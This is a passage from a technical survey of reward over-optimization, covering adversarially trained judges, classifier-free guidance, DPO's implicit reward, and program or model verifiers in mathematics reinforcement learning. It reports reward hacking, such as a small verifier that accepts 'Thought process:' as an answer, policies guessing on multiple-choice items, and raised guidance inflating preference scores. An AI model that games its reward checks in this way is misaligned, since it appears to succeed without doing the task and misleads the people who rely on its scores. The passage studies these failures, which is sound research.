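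Making text judges more robust has reduced their accuracy less, however. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' image classifier by about 6 percentage points, while the combined reward model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points and Adv-RM's rose by 0.7. The text attacks mostly add errors or irrelevant content, so a judge can probably learn to ignore them without losing much useful information. Zhao and colleagues' judge still agreed with human graders as well as before after it was trained to reject unfinished solutions.

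Labeling the optimized examples correctly is the harder problem. CLIP-JEM treats an image made by optimizing random pixels to raise the score as worse than a real photograph, which is a safe assumption. Similarly, Adv-RM treats an answer as bad if a second reward model rates it far below the first, which is usually right for gibberish. This is riskier with a strong policy, whose unusual answers may be better than anything in the training data. If they are, training the judge to reject them would make it penalize real improvements.

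## Doing without the separate judge

Retraining a judge works only if someone can label the new outputs correctly. A developer can instead drop the separate judge and get the signal elsewhere. Image makers largely did this when they moved from CLIP guidance to classifier-free guidance, which uses the generator's own predictions. Language model developers can do the same with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a reward model, or with rule-based checking, in which a program compares answers with a reference.

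### Guidance from the generator's own predictions

Developers first steered diffusion models with the gradient of an image classifier trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that this resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier. The standard measures of image quality also rely on classifiers, so guided images might score well only because they fool classifiers.

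Their alternative trains a single network to predict the noise in a noisy image z. The network normally receives the image's label or caption c, but training leaves it blank at random, for example in 10% or 20% of cases. The network therefore learns to predict the noise both with the caption, ε(z, c), and without it, ε(z).

Predicting noise also reveals which changes would make an image more probable. At noise level σ, the predicted noise is roughly −σ times the gradient of the image's log-probability. By Bayes' rule, p(c|z) is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z), so taking logarithms and then gradients gives

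$$\nabla_z \log p(c \mid z) = \nabla_z \log p(z \mid c) - \nabla_z \log p(z) \approx -\frac{1}{\sigma}\big[\varepsilon(z,c) - \varepsilon(z)\big]$$

The left side is the gradient of a classifier that estimates how well the caption fits the image. The difference between the two predictions thus does the work of a classifier that nobody trained. Sampling adds w times this difference to the ordinary prediction:

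$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon(z,c) + w\,\big[\varepsilon(z,c) - \varepsilon(z)\big]$$

Many developers quote the guidance scale as 1 + w, so that a scale of 1 means no extra guidance.

### Why this signal is harder to exploit

A classifier only has to tell captions apart, which it can do from a few features while ignoring the rest of the image, so its gradient may add a faint texture that no photograph contains. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that classifier-free guidance instead relies on a density that must account for the image's full structure. If the network has learned that density well, a texture strengthens the guidance towards "cat" only when it is more common in pictures of cats than in other pictures.

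Ho and Salimans also argue that the network's predictions are not constrained to be gradients of anything, so their difference is generally not the exact gradient of any classifier, and following it is not an attack on one. This removes a known danger but doesn't guarantee a useful direction. They acknowledge that classifiers derived from generative models through Bayes' rule often do worse than ones trained directly. The stronger evidence is that classifier-free guidance worked, including with GLIDE's raters, who preferred it to CLIP guidance.

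### What strong guidance exaggerates

In theory, guidance aims for a distribution proportional to p(z|c)¹⁺ʷ/p(z)ʷ. Suppose some trait, measured on a standard scale, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all images. Among images with a given caption, it has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If both distributions are normal, the guided one has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2(1+w)}{2+w}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2+w}$$

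At w = 3, the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.2. The guided images show the trait more strongly than real images with that caption do, and they vary less. Even perfect predictions would have this effect, so it doesn't depend on any judge's error.

Ho and Salimans found the same trade-off on ImageNet. In the table, a lower FID means the images are closer to real ones. The Inception score is high when a standard classifier confidently recognizes each image and the images cover many classes.

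| Guidance strength w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both measures. With more guidance, the classifier's score kept rising even though sampling never used that classifier, and the images became less like real ones. Strongly guided images also had saturated colours and less variety. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) reports that stronger guidance can change a picture's whole composition. Guiding only part of the sampling process kept the composition and colours while making details sharper.

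Newer judges often miss this damage. *Guidance Matters* (2026) raised the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20. For "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.60 as the picture deteriorated. Across a set of prompts, the CLIP score and ImageReward also rose with stronger guidance, while PickScore and an aesthetics predictor did not rise consistently. The team then compared eight newer guidance methods with ordinary guidance of equivalent strength. The methods' win rates fell considerably, which means that much of their apparent advantage came from stronger guidance. The team had designed one of the eight to raise preference scores without improving the pictures. Researchers who choose methods by such scores are optimizing against the judge, even if no sampler uses it.

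### Why image makers brought scorers back

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the match between a picture and its caption without a separate judge. It did not replace a judge of what people like, because web captions rarely record which of two matching pictures people would prefer. *Human Preference Score* (2023) collected people's choices between images that Stable Diffusion had made from the same prompt. Neither the CLIP score nor the usual quality measures predicted these choices well. The team trained the first HPS model on the choices and used it to adapt Stable Diffusion. The reward-based methods that followed, such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO, again optimized against outside scorers.

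### A reward model inside the policy

DPO tries to learn what people like without a separate scorer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength b, π = π₀e^{r/b}/Z. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = b \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + b \log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, which anyone can read off by comparing it with the starting model. Z is impractical to compute, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Putting the log-ratios into the usual reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

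$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(b \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - b \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response y_w relative to the rejected one y_l, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. It needs no reward model or new samples. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as PPO.

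The log-ratio has the same form as the guidance difference:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log p(z \mid c) - \log p(z)$$

DPO and classifier-free guidance both compare a model that has extra information with one that lacks it. The extra information is people's preferences in DPO and the caption in guidance.

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use this resemblance directly. They fine-tune an image generator with DPO, treat it as the prediction "with the caption" and the original generator as the one "without", and amplify the difference by w during sampling. If DPO has reached its optimum, this aims for

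$$\pi_0 \left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{w} \propto \pi_0\, e^{\,w r/b}$$

which is the best policy for a KL penalty of b/w. A short fine-tuning run with strong guidance can thus replace a longer run, which might overfit. Jiang and colleagues report higher preference scores than ordinary DPO, along with better FID and more variety. The last two results are more convincing, because several of the preference models they used are among those that favour strong guidance.

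### Over-optimization without a reward model

Methods like DPO over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The tests used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained at seven penalty strengths. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse.

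The losses help explain this. A single comparison records only which response won, and DPO's loss on it keeps shrinking as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, without reaching a minimum. IPO's loss is smallest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. In the experiments, IPO stayed closer to the starting model and showed little or no over-optimization at the largest model size.

A second problem is that the comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, and one labeler prefers the first while another prefers the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives both the same probability. That could mean giving each 50%, or giving each 1% and putting the other 98% on responses that nobody has compared. In a toy experiment with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences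 outside the data. In the summary experiments, however, quality improved at first as the preferred responses became less probable, and it declined only later.

The implicit reward still tracked favoured traits such as length, most closely in the smallest model. Correcting for length changed when over-optimization occurred but did not prevent it. For a given model size, neither of the usual training statistics, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, predicted the win rate. A developer who drops the judge from training therefore still needs a held-out judge to decide when to stop. GPT-4 was the held-out judge here, so any bias it shared with the preference data would have gone unnoticed.

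### How well the implicit reward generalizes

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences, using language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same source, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. When the prompts or responses came from a different source, the ordinary reward model was ahead in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

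That small difference mattered more in training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either the ordinary reward model or the implicit one to choose between responses. The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. DPO had simplified training by removing the separate reward model, but the policy improved more when one was added back. The experiments used small models from 2024, so the size of the difference may not be the same for current ones.

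### When a program checks the answer

A program that checks answers has no learned weights to exploit, but it still makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues had found that such programs recognized only 86% of correct mathematics answers on average. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026) tested answers that are harder to compare, such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. The widely used program math-verify did not recognize −4ni and −4in as the same, because the symbols were in a different order and the i was formatted differently in one answer.

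The team collected 168 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and had people settle each case. o3 was right in 94.05% of them and math-verify in the rest. The sample left out every answer on which the two agreed, so these figures do not measure overall accuracy. Math-verify erred in both directions, wrongly rejecting 70 answers and wrongly accepting 88.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR has mostly numerical answers, and the team's own Principia Collection has only the harder kind. The table gives the model's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 13.3 before training.

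| Verifier during training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (program) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for easy answers. For hard ones, using the program lost most of the benefit of training, and using the small verifier left the policy worse than before training. The small verifier had looked far better than the program because it agreed with people on 82.7% of the 168 disputed answers. Exploitation probably caused its failure, since Zhao and colleagues had found that it often accepted "Thought process:" as an answer, but the benchmark scores alone can't establish this.

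The same verifier did not always ruin training. In a second experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 competition-style problems with hard-to-check answers. Its average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2 to 37.7 with the small verifier. They also compared a program with a 32-billion-parameter judge that they had trained on the policy's own answers:

| Reward | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
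|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| 32B judge with the reference answer | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| 32B judge without it | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, without it | 37.3 | 36.0 |

The best results came from problems that the program could not grade reliably, so restricting training to answers that a program can check gives up some performance. However, the large judge may have succeeded largely because it was far more capable than the policy. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers to the hard-to-check problems, the score reached only 38.8. A laboratory training the strongest existing model has no stronger one to use as a judge.

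### What the checkable signal leaves out

Even an exact check can reward the wrong skill. Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to verify, so Aggarwal and colleagues also generated multiple-choice problems on the same subjects as the Principia Collection. Training on these raised the eight-benchmark average to only 25.2, against 31.8 for the original problems, and gave lower scores than the original problems did even on multiple-choice tests. They suspect that the policy learned to work backwards from the options. It could also earn rewards by guessing, so choosing the correct option was weak evidence that it could derive the answer.

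For open-ended requests, there is often no correct answer to check against. A program can count words, but it can't tell whether a story is good or whether advice suits the person who asked. A reference answer doesn't solve the problem, because two excellent answers may have hardly a sentence in common. For such requests, Aggarwal and colleagues went back to a learned judge. They had Qwen3-1.7B compare pairs of its own answers to 1,000 user prompts, and training on these judgments raised the model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 37.5% to 43.9%. GPT-4o judged the benchmark comparisons, so the evidence of improvement also came from a learned judge.

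Removing the separate judge removes one target for the optimizer, but it doesn't close the gap between the training signal and what people want. It has worked best where the data already records the goal, as with captions that describe a picture or reference answers to simple mathematics problems. Human preferences are harder to record. DPO learns them from a limited set of comparisons, as a reward model does, and it can push the policy beyond what those comparisons support.
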